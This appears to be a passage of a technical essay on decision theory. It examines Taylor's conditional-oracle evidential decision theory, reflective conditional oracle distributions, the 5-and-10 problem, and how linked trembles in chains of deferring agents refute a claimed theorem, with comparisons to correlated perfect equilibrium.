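This oracle meets both conditions, yet the first agent never defers and both agents get 1/2. The oracle's freedom to answer either way at the threshold resolved the liar paradox, but it also allows the second agent to act badly.

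### Asking about conditional probabilities

Evidential evaluation needs conditional probabilities. Taylor considered getting them from an ordinary reflective oracle, but suspected that the oracle could return anything when the condition had probability zero. An agent in the 5-and-10 problem could then always take the 10 because it expects something bad from the 5, or always take the 5 because it expects something bad from the 10. Taylor noticed that always taking the 5 is extremely unstable, because the agent's estimates become correct as soon as it gives any probability to taking the 10.

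To make use of this, Taylor defines a conditional oracle, which compares two conditional probabilities. A question names four programs, which can be written X, C, Y and D. It asks whether X is more likely to return 1 given that C does, or Y is more likely to return 1 given that D does. To avoid dividing, the definition compares two products:

P(X and C) × P(D) with P(Y and D) × P(C).

Here P(X and C) is the probability that both X and C return 1, and likewise for the others. The larger product determines the answer. If the products are equal, either answer is allowed. This includes the case where C has probability zero, because both products are then zero.

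Each conditional oracle gives a fixed answer to every question, so the randomness comes from drawing the oracle from a conditional oracle distribution (COD), a probability distribution over these oracles. The questions are about how the programs behave when the oracle is drawn from that same distribution.

Taylor calls the resulting theory COEDT, for conditional-oracle evidential decision theory. It represents a decision problem as a program that contains the agent and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A payoff of 1/2 becomes an even chance of success. An agent with two actions asks the oracle which action gives the higher conditional chance of success, then takes that action.

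In the 5-and-10 problem, taking the 10 counts as success. If the agent takes the 10 with probability 0.001, the product for the 10 is 0.001 × 0.999 and the product for the 5 is zero, so the oracle has to favour the 10. If the agent never takes the 10, both products are zero and the oracle may favour the 5. Taylor therefore derives the oracle's answers from limits of fully mixed distributions, which give every possible oracle some probability, and proves that a two-action agent then always takes the 10. The cosmic-ray example doesn't arise here, because the agent takes the 10 only when the draw produces an oracle that favours it, and the payoff depends only on the bill.

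### Adding a third bill

The oracle has only two possible answers, so an agent that follows a single answer can choose between only two actions. For causal agents with more actions, Fallenstein and colleagues suggest that the agent compare actions 0 and 1, then compare the better of them with action 2, and so on through every action. A single agent makes all the comparisons, so it never has to defer.

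Taylor instead splits the decision-maker into several agents with two actions each. With four actions, the chain looks like this:

```
First agent
 ├─ takes action 1
 └─ defers ──► Second agent
                ├─ takes action 2
                └─ defers ──► Third agent
                               ├─ takes action 3
                               └─ takes action 4
```

A chain always needs one agent fewer than there are actions. All the agents run the same code, but each receives its position in the chain as an input, so they can make different choices.

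Taylor illustrates the construction with three bills, worth 5, 10 and 15 dollars. On the scale from 0 to 1, their payoffs are 0, 1/2 and 1. The order in which the chain offers them determines which game the two agents play:

| Bill the first agent can take | Keeps control (s) | Second agent acts badly (b) | Second agent acts well (g) | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dollars | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | Game 2 |
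| 10 dollars | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | Game 1 |
| 15 dollars | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | Deferring is never worthwhile |

So both running examples can arise from one decision-maker choosing among the same three bills. If the chain offers the 15 first, the first agent can take it, and then the second agent's choice doesn't matter. In the other two orders, the decision-maker gets the 15 only if the first agent defers and the second acts well.

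Conflicting goals can't be a reason for the agents to distrust each other, since the same program determines the payoff for all of them. They also run the same code, so the second is no less competent than the first. The only remaining reason for distrust is lack of motivation, and Taylor raises this worry about a second agent that never gets control.

To see how it could happen in the chain, suppose the first agent can take the 10 or defer. The second agent asks the oracle whether success is more likely given that it chooses the 15 or the 5. The question doesn't condition on the first agent having deferred, so the second agent is in the same position as the junior engineer who leaves sealed instructions. If the two agents' choices are independent, the chance of success is higher by q given the 15, as in Game 1. When q is zero, the chances are equal, so the oracle may favour the 5.

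The first agent in the chain also faces the 5-and-10 problem, because it knows it won't defer. If it never defers, a condition in its question to the oracle has probability zero, so the oracle may tell it to take the 10 even if the second agent would certainly choose the 15. In a Nash equilibrium of Game 1, the first agent can keep control only if p is at most 1/2. With a conditional oracle that has to be right only when both conditions have positive probability, it can keep control for any p.

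Agents further down a chain may have even less at stake. With ten actions there are nine agents, and the last gets control only if the other eight all defer. If each defers only by mistake, independently and with probability 0.01, this happens with probability 0.01⁸, or 10⁻¹⁶.

Taylor originally argued that fully mixed distributions prevent the collapse because they give every agent in the chain some chance of getting control. According to a correction later added to the post, they don't always prevent it.

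## How are fully mixed oracles meant to keep the second agent motivated?

A conditional oracle may give any answer when a question's condition has probability zero. This freedom lets the agent in the 5-and-10 problem keep taking the 5 and lets a chain of agents collapse. Taylor's remedy is to tie the answers to nearby cases in which nothing has probability zero, much as Selten's trembles do for strategies.

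### Adding noise to an ordinary oracle

Taylor had worked on a simpler version of this idea three years earlier. The *MIRIx Stanford report* describes a May 2015 workshop where Taylor and five others looked for reflective-oracle versions of equilibrium refinements from game theory. To imitate trembling hands, they added a little noise to the programs' oracle calls, found a reflective oracle for the noisy programs, and let the noise shrink to zero. The limit of these oracles is a trembling-hand reflective oracle.

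The report gives only the definition, but it can be applied to Game 1 with causal agents. Suppose noise reverses each answer with probability 0.01. Even if the oracle always tells the first agent to keep control, that agent still defers one time in a hundred. The second agent's test program then returns 1 with probability (1 + q)/2 = 0.505. This is above the threshold of 1/2, so the oracle has to answer "yes", and the second agent acts well with probability 0.99. The first agent's test program then returns 1 with probability 0.99/2 + 1/4 = 0.745, so the oracle has to tell it to defer, and the collapse no longer occurs.

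This calculation treats the noise in the two calls as independent. Fallenstein and colleagues likewise assume that the oracle's answers to separate calls are independent, even when the question is the same. An accidental deferral therefore gives no information about what the second agent will do.

*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* drops the assumption. A whole oracle, with a fixed answer to every question, is selected at random, so the answers to different questions can be linked. For the two drivers who must pick a side of the road, the selection might be between an oracle that sends both to the left and one that sends both to the right, with equal probability. The drivers then never collide, even though neither can predict the side.

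Linked answers have a mathematical advantage because any mixture of two reflective distributions of this kind is also reflective, which isn't true of ordinary reflective oracles. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether its own chance of returning 1 is above 1/2, then return 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if "no". An ordinary reflective oracle can answer "yes" with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, but not 1/4, which is the average of 0 and 1/2. Taylor's conditional oracle distributions follow the newer design, so they also allow linked answers.

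### When does one distribution lead to another?

The definitions in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* start from a finite set of programs that always halt, return 0 or 1, and may ask the oracle only about programs in the set. A question names four programs, so a set of three programs allows 3⁴ = 81 questions and 2⁸¹ conditional oracles. A COD is fully mixed if it gives each of these oracles a probability above zero, for example by making them all equally likely.

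Let Q be the COD that the questions are about, and R the COD that answers them. Q determines how often each program returns 1 when its oracle is drawn at random from Q. Q weakly leads to R if R answers every question about Q correctly. This means that if the two products in a question differ under Q, an oracle drawn from R must favour the side with the larger product with probability 1. If the products are equal, R may give either answer with any probability.

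It would be too permissive to call a COD reflective whenever it weakly leads to itself. A COD under which the agent always takes the 5 would qualify, because both products in the agent's question are zero.

Under Taylor's stricter relation, Q leads to R if there is a sequence of fully mixed CODs Q₁, Q₂, … approaching Q and a sequence of CODs R₁, R₂, … approaching R, such that each Qₙ weakly leads to Rₙ, meaning that Rₙ answers correctly about Qₙ. The relation is therefore the closure of the set of pairs in which a fully mixed COD weakly leads to another, which is that set together with the limits of its sequences.

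If Q leads to several CODs in this way, it is also defined as leading to every mixture of them, a set called their convex hull. Taylor adds this condition because the existence proof requires it, and leaves open whether the relation already included these mixtures without it.

A COD is reflective if it leads to itself.

Taylor proves that if Q leads to R, it also weakly leads to R, so the stricter relation still requires correct answers wherever the original one did. If Q is fully mixed, meaning it gives every oracle a positive probability, the two relations are the same because no conditional probabilities are undefined.

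The approximations Q₁, Q₂, … don't have to be reflective. In the 5-and-10 problem they can't be, because each includes some chance of taking the 5 even though the correct answer is always the 10. One reader commented under *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* that the oracle is always right but is also a limit of slightly wrong oracles. Taylor describes the result as an equilibrium that isn't extremely unstable, and likens it to trembling-hand perfection. It most closely resembles the test that requires an equilibrium strategy to be a best reply to every member of a sequence of fully mixed strategies.

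### Why does a reflective COD exist?

A stricter definition might have ruled out every COD. Taylor shows that it doesn't by using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which concerns rules that assign a set of points to each point in a space. Here each point is a COD, and the rule assigns to it all the CODs it leads to. Since there are finitely many oracles, a COD is just a finite list of probabilities that add up to 1, and the space of all such lists has the shape the theorem requires. The theorem then guarantees that some point belongs to its own set, provided that

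- every set contains at least one point,
- every set is convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members, and
- the graph of the rule is closed, meaning that if a sequence of points approaches a limit, and members of their sets also approach a limit, the second limit is in the set of the first.

The liar program from the discussion of reflective oracles shows why such conditions matter. If the oracle answers "yes" to that program with probability r, the correct answer is "yes" when r is below 1/2 and "no" when r is above it. The graph of the correct probability of "yes" against r is therefore a horizontal line at 1 for r below 1/2 and a horizontal line at 0 for r above it. A solution is a point where the graph crosses the diagonal, so that the actual probability equals the correct one. At r = 1/2, the oracle may answer "yes" with any probability. This set of allowed probabilities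 is convex, so a vertical segment joins the two lines and crosses the diagonal at 1/2. Without that segment, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 and miss the diagonal.

*Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map* had used the same three conditions to show how the earlier reflective distributions change when a game's payoffs change. CODs meet the second condition automatically because their definition includes all mixtures.

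Every set contains at least one point because every Q leads to at least one COD. To show this, we mix any Q with a small share, 1/n, of a fully mixed COD. The result is fully mixed, and it weakly leads to at least one COD because each question has either one correct answer or no restriction, and we can settle the questions one at a time. As n grows, these mixtures approach Q. The CODs they weakly lead to may not converge, but they lie in a bounded space with finitely many dimensions, so some subsequence of them does. Q leads to the limit of that subsequence.

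The closed graph condition is harder to prove. The closure has a closed graph by construction, but Taylor has to check that it stays closed after forming mixtures. Every mixture of CODs can be written using at most a fixed number of CODs, so any convergent sequence of mixtures has a subsequence in which each COD and each weight converges. The limit of the mixtures is then a mixture of the limiting CODs. All three conditions therefore hold, and by Kakutani's theorem some COD leads to itself.

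The theorem doesn't establish how many reflective CODs exist or whether the agents do well under them. It also covers only finite sets of programs, and Taylor lists the infinite case as an open question.

### Why the agent takes the 10

In the 5-and-10 problem, taking the 10 counts as success, and the agent takes whichever bill the oracle favours. Let Q be a reflective COD, and consider any fully mixed Qₙ in a sequence that approaches it. Some oracles recommend the 10 and others the 5. Since Qₙ gives all of them positive probability, the agent takes the 10 with some probability ε strictly between 0 and 1. Both conditional probabilities are therefore defined, and the two products are

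P(success and 10) × P(5) = ε(1 − ε)

P(success and 5) × P(10) = 0.

The first is larger, however small ε is. Every COD that Qₙ weakly leads to therefore makes the agent take the 10 with probability 1. This also holds for the limit of any sequence of such CODs, and for any mixture of such limits. Q is such a mixture because it leads to itself, so the agent takes the 10 under Q. This is Theorem 4 in Taylor's post.

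The difference between the two relations is clearest when we apply both to the same CODs:

| What the agent does under Q | Q weakly leads to | Q leads to | Is Q reflective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the 5 | CODs with any choice | only CODs that take the 10 | No |
| Takes each bill half the time | only CODs that take the 10 | only CODs that take the 10 | No |
| Always takes the 10 | CODs with any choice | only CODs that take the 10 | Yes, if its other answers also fit |

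The proof doesn't depend on what the agent does under Q. Every COD leads only to CODs under which the agent takes the 10, so the bad prediction can't be self-fulfilling.

Taylor considers this a new kind of solution to the problem. Earlier solutions used causal interventions, random exploration, or proof-based agents that consider mathematical models in which false statements are true. COEDT needs nearby CODs in which the agent sometimes takes the 5, but the agent never actually has to take it. Taylor suggests that these nearby CODs are the closest thing COEDT has to counterfactuals, which are imagined situations where an agent does something it won't actually do.

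### Adding the 15

Theorem 5 extends the claim to three bills and a chain of two agents. In its proof, the chance of success is 1/2 if the first agent takes its own bill, whatever the second agent does, and 1 if the first agent defers. So the first agent must be the one that can take the 10, while the second can take the 5 or the 15. These are the payoffs of Game 1. The theorem states that under every reflective COD, the first agent defers and the second acts well.

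Taylor starts with the second agent and reuses the argument of Theorem 4. The two agents put different questions to the oracle, so under a fully mixed Qₙ each of the four combinations of choices has a positive probability. Their choices may be linked, however, so let α be the probability that the first agent defers given that the second would act well, and β the probability that it defers given that the second would act badly. The second agent's chances of success are

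given that it would act well: (1 − α) × 1/2 + α × 1 = (1 + α)/2

given that it would act badly: (1 − β) × 1/2 + β × 0 = (1 − β)/2.

Both α and β are above zero, so the first chance is above 1/2 and the second is below it. Correct answers about Qₙ therefore make the second agent act well with certainty, however the two choices are linked. This also holds in the limits, so p = 1 under every reflective COD.

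In Game 1, then, fully mixed approximations motivate the second agent even if it never gets control. The strength of its incentive doesn't matter, because a conditional oracle compares the products exactly, and a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ determines the answer as fully as a difference of 1/2. Under the logit rule, by contrast, rare deferrals gave the second agent too weak an incentive to have much effect.

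### Is deferring really worth 1?

In the remaining step, the first agent has a 1/2 chance of success if it keeps control. The proof puts its chance at 1 if it defers, because the second agent acts well, and concludes that the first agent defers.

The trouble is that these two claims are about different CODs. The second agent acts well with certainty under Rₙ, the COD that answers the questions. But the first agent's question is about Qₙ, which is fully mixed, so under Qₙ the second agent sometimes acts badly after a deferral. The value of deferring is

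P(second acts well | first defers), calculated under Qₙ.

This is always below 1. The theorem could still hold, since deferring only has to be worth more than 1/2, but the proof doesn't show even that.

The argument would be complete if the two agents' choices were independent under Qₙ. Let pₙ be the overall probability that the second agent acts well under Qₙ. The second agent acts well with certainty under the reflective COD, and the approximations converge to that COD, so pₙ approaches 1. With independence, the first agent's deferring doesn't change the probability that the second acts well. Deferring is then worth pₙ, which is above 1/2 from some point in the sequence onwards. From that point on, correct answers always lead the first agent to defer, and the same holds in the limit. This reasoning also works backwards through longer chains, so with independent trembles COEDT would take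 the most valuable of any number of bills, whatever their order in the chain.

This argument requires more than the proof of Theorem 4. It needs the approximations to approach a COD under which the second agent already acts well, so it relies on that COD being reflective.

Independence isn't always necessary. If qₙ is the probability that the first agent defers under Qₙ, the share of deferrals that coincide with a bad choice is at most (1 − pₙ)/qₙ. With pₙ = 0.999 and qₙ = 0.2, for example, that is 0.005. So if the first agent defers with positive probability under the reflective COD, only a tiny share of deferrals coincide with bad choices, and deferring is worth nearly 1. The gap in the proof matters only when q is zero in the limit, but this is the case in which deferral collapses in the original game.

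A fully mixed COD must give every oracle a positive probability, but it doesn't have to make the agents' choices independent. A single oracle answers both agents, and the probabilities can link its answers in any way. In both distributions below, the first agent defers 2% of the time and the second would act well 98% of the time.

| | Independent choices | Linked choices |
|---|---|---|
| First defers, second would act well | 0.0196 | 0.001 |
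| First defers, second would act badly | 0.0004 | 0.019 |
| First keeps control, second would act well | 0.9604 | 0.979 |
| First keeps control, second would act badly | 0.0196 | 0.001 |
| **Chance of success if the second would act well** | 0.51 | 0.5005 |
| **Chance of success if the second would act badly** | 0.49 | 0.025 |
| **Chance of success if the first defers** | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| **Chance of success if the first keeps control** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

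In both columns, the correct answer for the second agent is to act well. But in the linked column, 19 of every 20 deferrals coincide with one of the second agent's rare bad choices. Deferring is worth only 0.05, so the correct answer for the first agent is to keep control. An engineer in this position would believe that a colleague is 98% reliable in general, but almost certain to wreck the machine on the rare occasions when the engineer hands over the job.

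Requiring independence only of the reflective COD itself wouldn't help. If the first agent is certain to keep control and the second is certain to act well, their choices are already independent, because neither varies. The harmful dependence is in the approximations, between events whose probabilities go to zero. In the existence proof, Taylor constructs CODs that answer each question independently, but the first agent's question is about other CODs, not the ones giving the answers.

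Selten's trembles avoid the problem because he assumes that separate agents make mistakes independently. Independent trembles also support a reflective COD in Game 1 under which the first agent defers and the pair takes the 15. Theorem 5 states that every reflective COD has this result. Both the theorem and its proof fail, because distributions like the linked one can converge to a reflective COD under which the first agent never defers.

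## When do fully mixed oracles fail?

In Game 1, linked choices can keep the first agent from ever deferring. Taylor found a different failure in Game 2, where the first agent defers but the second may accept 1/2 when it could get 1. With the three bills, the decision-maker passes over the 5, reaches the choice between the 10 and the 15, and takes the 10.

The only Nash equilibrium of Game 2 is the good one, so COEDT can fail even when no refinement is needed.

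### Taylor's counterexample in numbers

Suppose the first agent always defers and the second always acts badly. Acting well then has probability zero, so the second agent's estimate of its value has to come from fully mixed CODs nearby. One such COD might produce the following behaviour. (The numbers are a fresh illustration, as Taylor describes the case only in words.)

| First agent | Second agent | Probability | Payoff |
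|---|---|---|---|
| Defers | Acts badly | 0.98 | 1/2 |
| Keeps control | Acts badly | 0.01 | 0 |
| Keeps control | Acts well | 0.008 | 0 |
| Defers | Acts well | 0.002 | 1 |

The second agent acts well with total probability 0.01, and the first agent defers in only a fifth of those cases. The expected payoff is therefore 0.002/0.01 = 0.2 given that the second agent acts well, and 0.49/0.99, or about 0.495, given that it acts badly. Since the second figure is higher, the correct answer to the second agent's question is to act badly.

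The first agent's expected payoff is 0.492/0.982, or about 0.501, if it defers and 0 if it keeps control, so it should defer. Correct answers about this distribution thus lead to the behaviour we started with.

In the engineers' version of Game 2, the junior intends to do a careless job and plans a thorough one only by a rare slip. In four out of five of those cases, the senior also slips and holds on to the machine. The junior takes this as a reason not to plan a thorough job. But the senior decides first, without seeing the junior's plan, so the plan can't cause the senior to hold on.

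Taylor calls this an irrational threat. In the market-entry game, the incumbent's threat to start a price war was empty, but the incumbent moved second, so it could at least have responded to entry. Here the supposed threat is that the first agent will take 0 if the second plans to act well. Carrying it out would hurt the first agent too, and the first agent can't know whether the second plans to act well. The threat has zero probability of being carried out under the final COD, yet it determines what the second agent does.

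### Is the limit reflective?

One bad approximation proves little, because a reflective COD has to be the limit of a whole sequence. To get one, replace the three small probabilities in the table with ε, 0.8ε and 0.2ε, and the large one with 1 − 2ε. Setting ε to 0.01 gives the original numbers. As ε shrinks,

- the payoff given that the second agent acts well stays at 0.2ε/ε = 0.2,
- the payoff given that it acts badly is (1 − 2ε)/(2 − 2ε), which approaches 1/2, and
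- the first agent always gets more than 0 by deferring.

The correct answers to both agents' questions therefore stay the same all the way to the limit.

A COD also has to answer questions that neither agent asks. The agents' questions involve at least five programs: the decision problem, the two agents, and, for each agent, a program that reverses its output. Five programs give 5⁴ = 625 possible questions, only two of which affect anybody's behaviour. For each question, both products are polynomials in ε. Two polynomials are either identical or keep the same order once ε is small enough, so below some value of ε no correct answer changes.

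Let Q be the COD that always selects one particular oracle that gives all these answers. Let each approximation Qₙ select this oracle with a probability close to 1 and spread the rest over all other oracles so that the agents act in the proportions above. Each Qₙ is fully mixed and weakly leads to Q, and the sequence approaches Q. By Taylor's definition, Q therefore leads to itself, so it is a reflective COD under which the pair gets 1/2.

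A different reflective COD gives the pair 1, because independent trembles support the good outcome. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* lists as open whether the set of reflective CODs is convex. The good COD and the bad one together show that it isn't. Suppose we mix them equally. The first agent still always defers, and the second acts well half the time. Both of the second agent's conditional probabilities now exist, and they are 1 and 1/2, so a correct oracle would make it act well every time. Under the mixture it does so only half the time, so the mixture isn't reflective.

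### When can the second agent go wrong?

Let q_g be the probability that the first agent defers given that the second acts well, and q_b the probability that it defers given that the second acts badly. The second agent's expected payoffs are

given that it acts well: s + q_g(g − s)

given that it acts badly: s + q_b(b − s).

The second agent acts well if q_g(g − s) is larger than q_b(b − s). In a fully mixed COD, q_g and q_b are both above zero. If s is at least b but less than g, the first product is positive and the second is zero or negative, so the second agent acts well however the choices are linked. This is why the argument about the second agent in Game 1 works.

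If s is below b, both products are positive and the links matter. The second agent prefers to act badly when

q_g / q_b < (b − s) / (g − s).

The right-hand side is 1/2 in Game 2. In the worked example, q_g is 0.2 and q_b is about 0.99, well within the range for failure.

The required link is stronger when more is at stake. If a careless job restored nine tenths of the machine's output, the junior would settle for it once a thorough plan made deferral just over 10% less likely, and the loss would be only 0.1. If a careless job restored only one hundredth, a thorough plan would have to make deferral a hundred times less likely. That seems far-fetched, but a fully mixed COD can contain links of any strength, so the pair could settle for 0.01 out of 1.

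The rare choices can be strongly linked even when the overall correlation is weak. In the worked example, the correlation coefficient between keeping control and acting well is about 0.59. If the second agent acts well a hundred times less often, the four probabilities in the table could be 0.9899, 0.01, 0.00008 and 0.00002. The payoff given that it acts well is still 0.2, so it still acts badly, but the correlation is only about 0.08. We can bring the correlation as close to zero as we like by making acting well even rarer.

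When s exceeds g and deferral is sufficiently more likely if the second agent acts well, the second agent can also prefer to act badly. This does no harm, because the first agent already has the best payoff and keeps it.

### The first agent's mistake in Game 1

The linked choices in the previous section led the first agent to keep control in Game 1. To check that a reflective COD can have this result, we can shrink the rare probabilities in a similar distribution. (This calculation is also new.)

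| First agent | Second agent | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps control | Acts well | 0.98 | 1/2 |
| Keeps control | Acts badly | 0.01 | 1/2 |
| Defers | Acts badly | 0.009 | 0 |
| Defers | Acts well | 0.001 | 1 |

The second agent should act well, because its expected payoff is 0.491/0.981, or about 0.5005, if it does and 0.005/0.019, or about 0.26, if it acts badly. But nine out of ten deferrals coincide with a bad choice, so deferring is worth only 0.1 to the first agent, and it keeps control.

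If we write the small probabilities as ε, 0.9ε and 0.1ε, then for every ε the value of deferring stays at 0.1 and the second agent still prefers to act well. The polynomial argument applies as before. The limit is therefore a reflective COD under which the first agent never defers, which confirms that Theorem 5 is false.

Taylor's step of adding mixtures can't exclude this COD, because it can only enlarge the set of CODs that a given COD leads to.

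The payoff is the same as in the original collapse, but here the second agent has a reason to act well. The first agent keeps control because it expects a low payoff from deferring. It never defers, so there is no correct value to contradict this estimate, as in the 5-and-10 problem.

The first agent's condition mirrors the second's. Let p_d be the probability that the second agent acts well given that the first defers. Deferring is worth b + p_d(g − b), so the first agent keeps control if p_d is below (s − b)/(g − b). This is the break-even value from the original two-step game, but the first agent now compares it with the probability that the second agent acts well in the rare cases of deferral, rather than in general.

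| Payoffs | Who can go wrong? | What the pair may get |
|---|---|---|
| s < b < g (Game 2) | Second agent, if q_g/q_b is below (b − s)/(g − s) | b or g |
| s = b < g | Neither | g |
| b < s < g (Game 1) | First agent, if p_d is below (s − b)/(g − b) | s or g |
| b < g < s | Second agent, harmlessly | s |

COEDT has a small success in the second row, where keeping control gives exactly the same payoff as a bad choice by the second agent. Each agent can get more than that amount only by doing its part, which is worthwhile if there is any chance that the other agent does too. Every reflective COD gives the pair g at these payoffs, whereas ordinary Nash equilibrium allows a collapse.

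### How far can the payoff fall?

With three distinct payoffs, the pair never gets the worst one, so a failure lowers their payoff from the best to the second best. Longer chains can lose much more.

A comment under the *MIRIx Stanford report* gives a simple test that helps show why fully mixed oracles can fail. The workshop had tried to define an equilibrium for agents who evaluate actions evidentially, as a limit of approximations. An outcome meets the proposed definition if, for every other action an agent could take, the other agents could respond in a way that leaves it no better off than in the original outcome. This is because we can build approximations in which the others nearly always respond that way when the agent takes the other action.

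Taylor's later definition requires every combination of actions to have a positive probability, but the workshop's definition didn't. With that requirement, ties can go either way. But in a common-payoff game, the outcome survives if some behaviour by the other agents would make each alternative strictly worse. The 5-and-10 problem has no other agents, so nothing can make the 10 look worse than the 5, and Theorem 4 holds. In Game 2, acting well looks worse if the first agent takes 0, and in Game 1, deferring looks worse if the second agent acts badly.

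Now suppose a chain offers ten bills, worth $1 to $10, in ascending order, and payoffs are proportional to their value. In 98% of cases, the first agent passes over the $1 bill and the second takes the $2 bill. In nearly all the remaining cases, the first agent takes the $1 bill and all the others choose at random. Every other combination has a far smaller probability.

The second agent then expects about $1.99 if it takes the $2 and about $1 if it defers, because it almost never defers unless the first agent has taken the $1. Later agents are in the same position, since any departure from their usual choice is a sign that the first agent has taken the $1. The first agent expects $1 if it takes the $1 and about $2 if it defers. Every agent therefore sticks to its usual choice, and this remains true in the limit, so the decision-maker takes $2 when it could have had $10.

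The same construction can support any bill in this chain except the smallest. In any chain of distinct bills, the decision-maker never gets less than the first bill offered, because the first agent can always take it and knows exactly what it is worth. The decision-maker may get any bill worth more than the first, or the first itself if some later bill is worth less. So the decision-maker is sure to take the best bill if the chain offers it first, but someone must already know which bill is best to arrange the chain that way.

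All of these outcomes except the best depend on threats that are never carried out and would harm everyone if they were. Similar results in game theory, called folk theorems, show how threats can sustain poor outcomes in repeated games.

### Do linked trembles do the damage on their own?

Both failures occur only when the agents' trembles are linked and the agents treat their own actions as evidence about the other's. We can see this by changing one condition at a time while keeping each agent's overall probabilities from the two tables. The first agent defers with probability 0.982 in the Game 2 example, and the second acts well with probability 0.981 in the Game 1 example.

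| Trembles | Evaluation | Game 2: second agent's payoff from acting well / badly | Game 1: first agent's payoff from deferring / keeping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Evidential | 0.982 / 0.491 | 0.981 / 0.5 |
| Independent | Causal | 0.982 / 0.491 | 0.981 / 0.5 |
| Linked | Causal | 0.982 / 0.491 | 0.981 / 0.5 |
| Linked | Evidential | 0.2 / 0.495 | 0.1 / 0.5 |

If the trembles are independent, one agent's action gives no information about the other's, so causal and evidential evaluation agree, as the *MIRIx Stanford report* notes for Nash equilibria. If the trembles are linked, an agent that evaluates causally ignores the link. Only the combination in the last row fails.

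The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. In Game 2, a second agent that evaluates causally compares q with q/2, and q is always larger because it is above zero in every approximation. In Game 1, trembles lead causal agents to the good outcome, as with the noisy oracles in the previous section, whether or not the trembles are linked. Without trembles, the original collapse returns.

*Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* develops an equilibrium concept for players whose choices are probabilistically dependent and who, like COEDT agents, maximise expected utility conditional on their own choices. It distinguishes this concept from correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974 and which also allows dependent choices. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator randomly draws a combination of strategies and privately tells each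 player only their own part. The players know the probabilities of the draw, and none can gain by disobeying.

The difference is in what each player compares. We can treat the approximation for Game 2 as such a draw and work out the second agent's payoffs after it hears from the mediator:

| Mediator's advice to the second agent | Chance that the first agent defers | Payoff from acting well | Payoff from acting badly |
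|---|---|---|---|
| Act badly | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| Act well | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A player in a correlated equilibrium compares payoffs within a row, because it has already received the advice and disobeying wouldn't change what the first agent does. In both rows, acting well has twice the payoff of acting badly. A COEDT agent knows the distribution but not which oracle was drawn, so it treats its own action as evidence about the draw. It therefore compares 0.2, for acting well when told to, with 0.495, for acting badly when told to.

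### Correlated errors without the failure

Correlated equilibrium alone doesn't prevent the original collapse. In Game 1, the mediator could always advise the first agent to keep control and the second to act badly, and neither would gain by disobeying. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (Huang, Kline and Man, 2025) adds trembles to correlated equilibrium and attributes the errors to the mediator rather than to the players. A single mediator error can send wrong advice to several players at once, much as one draw from a COD fixes the answers to both agents.

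A distribution over combinations of strategies is a correlated perfect equilibrium if some sequence of fully mixed distributions approaches it, and every piece of advice with positive probability in the limit is worth following under each distribution in the sequence. The errors may be linked in any way. Huang and colleagues prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium, and that no such equilibrium gives positive probability to a weakly dominated strategy.

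Game 2 illustrates the reasoning behind the second result. Suppose the mediator advises the second agent to act badly. Because the distribution is fully mixed, the first agent still defers with some probability x > 0 given that advice. Acting badly is then worth x/2 to the second agent and acting well is worth x, so the second agent would disobey, however the errors are linked and however small x is. Taylor's bad outcome therefore isn't a correlated perfect equilibrium.

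The bad outcome in Game 1, where the first agent keeps control although the second would act well, fails for a simpler reason, which is that it isn't a correlated equilibrium. When the mediator advises the first agent to keep control, that agent knows the second will certainly act well, so it would get 1 by disobeying and only 1/2 by obeying. The original collapse also fails, because it relies on the second agent acting badly, which is weakly dominated. In every two-step game where s is below g, the only correlated perfect equilibrium is for the first agent to defer and the second to act well.

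Huang and colleagues allow the kind of error that causes both failures of COEDT. In the bad outcome of Game 2, the first agent defers and the second acts badly. This failure occurs only if both agents depart from that behaviour together more often than the second departs alone. The bad outcome of Game 1 likewise requires joint departures to be more common than departures by the first agent alone. One three-player example in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* uses such errors, with a probability proportional to 7 for an outcome in which two players depart and 3 for an outcome in which only one of them does.

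Myerson's (1986) acceptable correlated equilibrium would not allow this. It also permits linked errors, but it requires departures by a larger group to be infinitely less likely than those by a smaller one. If we applied the same rule to the approximations behind a COD, q_g would approach 1 in Game 2 and p_d would approach 1 in Game 1. Neither bad outcome could then be reflective, even though the agents would still evaluate their actions evidentially.

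## Does the failure spread to games between separate agents?

The two agents in Games 1 and 2 share one payoff, but COEDT can also describe players with separate payoffs. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* leaves open which equilibrium concept applies to such games and whether players with identical payoffs do well. All the players consult the same randomly drawn oracle, so their choices can be linked both in the equilibrium and in the approximations behind it.

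### When every outcome has some probability

The easiest equilibria to describe are those in which every outcome, meaning every combination of the players' actions, has a positive probability. Such a distribution is a fully mixed conditional equilibrium if each player's expected payoff, conditional on its own action, is the same for all its actions. Two theorems connect these equilibria to oracles:

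- Every fully mixed conditional equilibrium is the result of some reflective COD.
- If a COD gives every outcome a positive probability but the result isn't a fully mixed conditional equilibrium, the COD isn't reflective.

Both results follow from the rule that the oracle can answer freely only when two options are tied. Their proofs treat a player with more than two actions as a chain of deferring agents and work backwards from the end of the chain.

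For the first theorem, the last agent in the chain chooses between two actions with the same conditional payoff, so the oracle may give it either answer. The agent before it can take an action or defer, and deferring leads to actions with the same payoff, so it also faces a tie. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, back to the first. Because every agent faces a tie, the COD can keep giving the mixture of answers that produced the distribution. Its answers to all other questions only have to be correct.

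For the second theorem, we go back along the chain until we reach an agent for whom one option has a higher payoff than the other. A correct oracle always recommends the better option. The agent then never takes the worse one, which contradicts the assumption that every outcome has a positive probability.

This argument is sound for players with two actions, but it overlooks something in longer chains. Each agent's question is about its own plan, whether or not the plan is used, so an unused plan can matter if it is linked to what other players do. Suppose a player has three actions and gets 1 if another player helps and 0 otherwise, while the other player's payoff never varies. The four cases below are equally likely. (The example is new.)

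| First agent in the chain | Second agent's plan | Chance of help |
|---|---|---|
| Takes action 1 | Action 2 | 0.4 |
| Takes action 1 | Action 3 | 0.6 |
| Defers | Action 2 | 0.6 |
| Defers | Action 3 | 0.4 |

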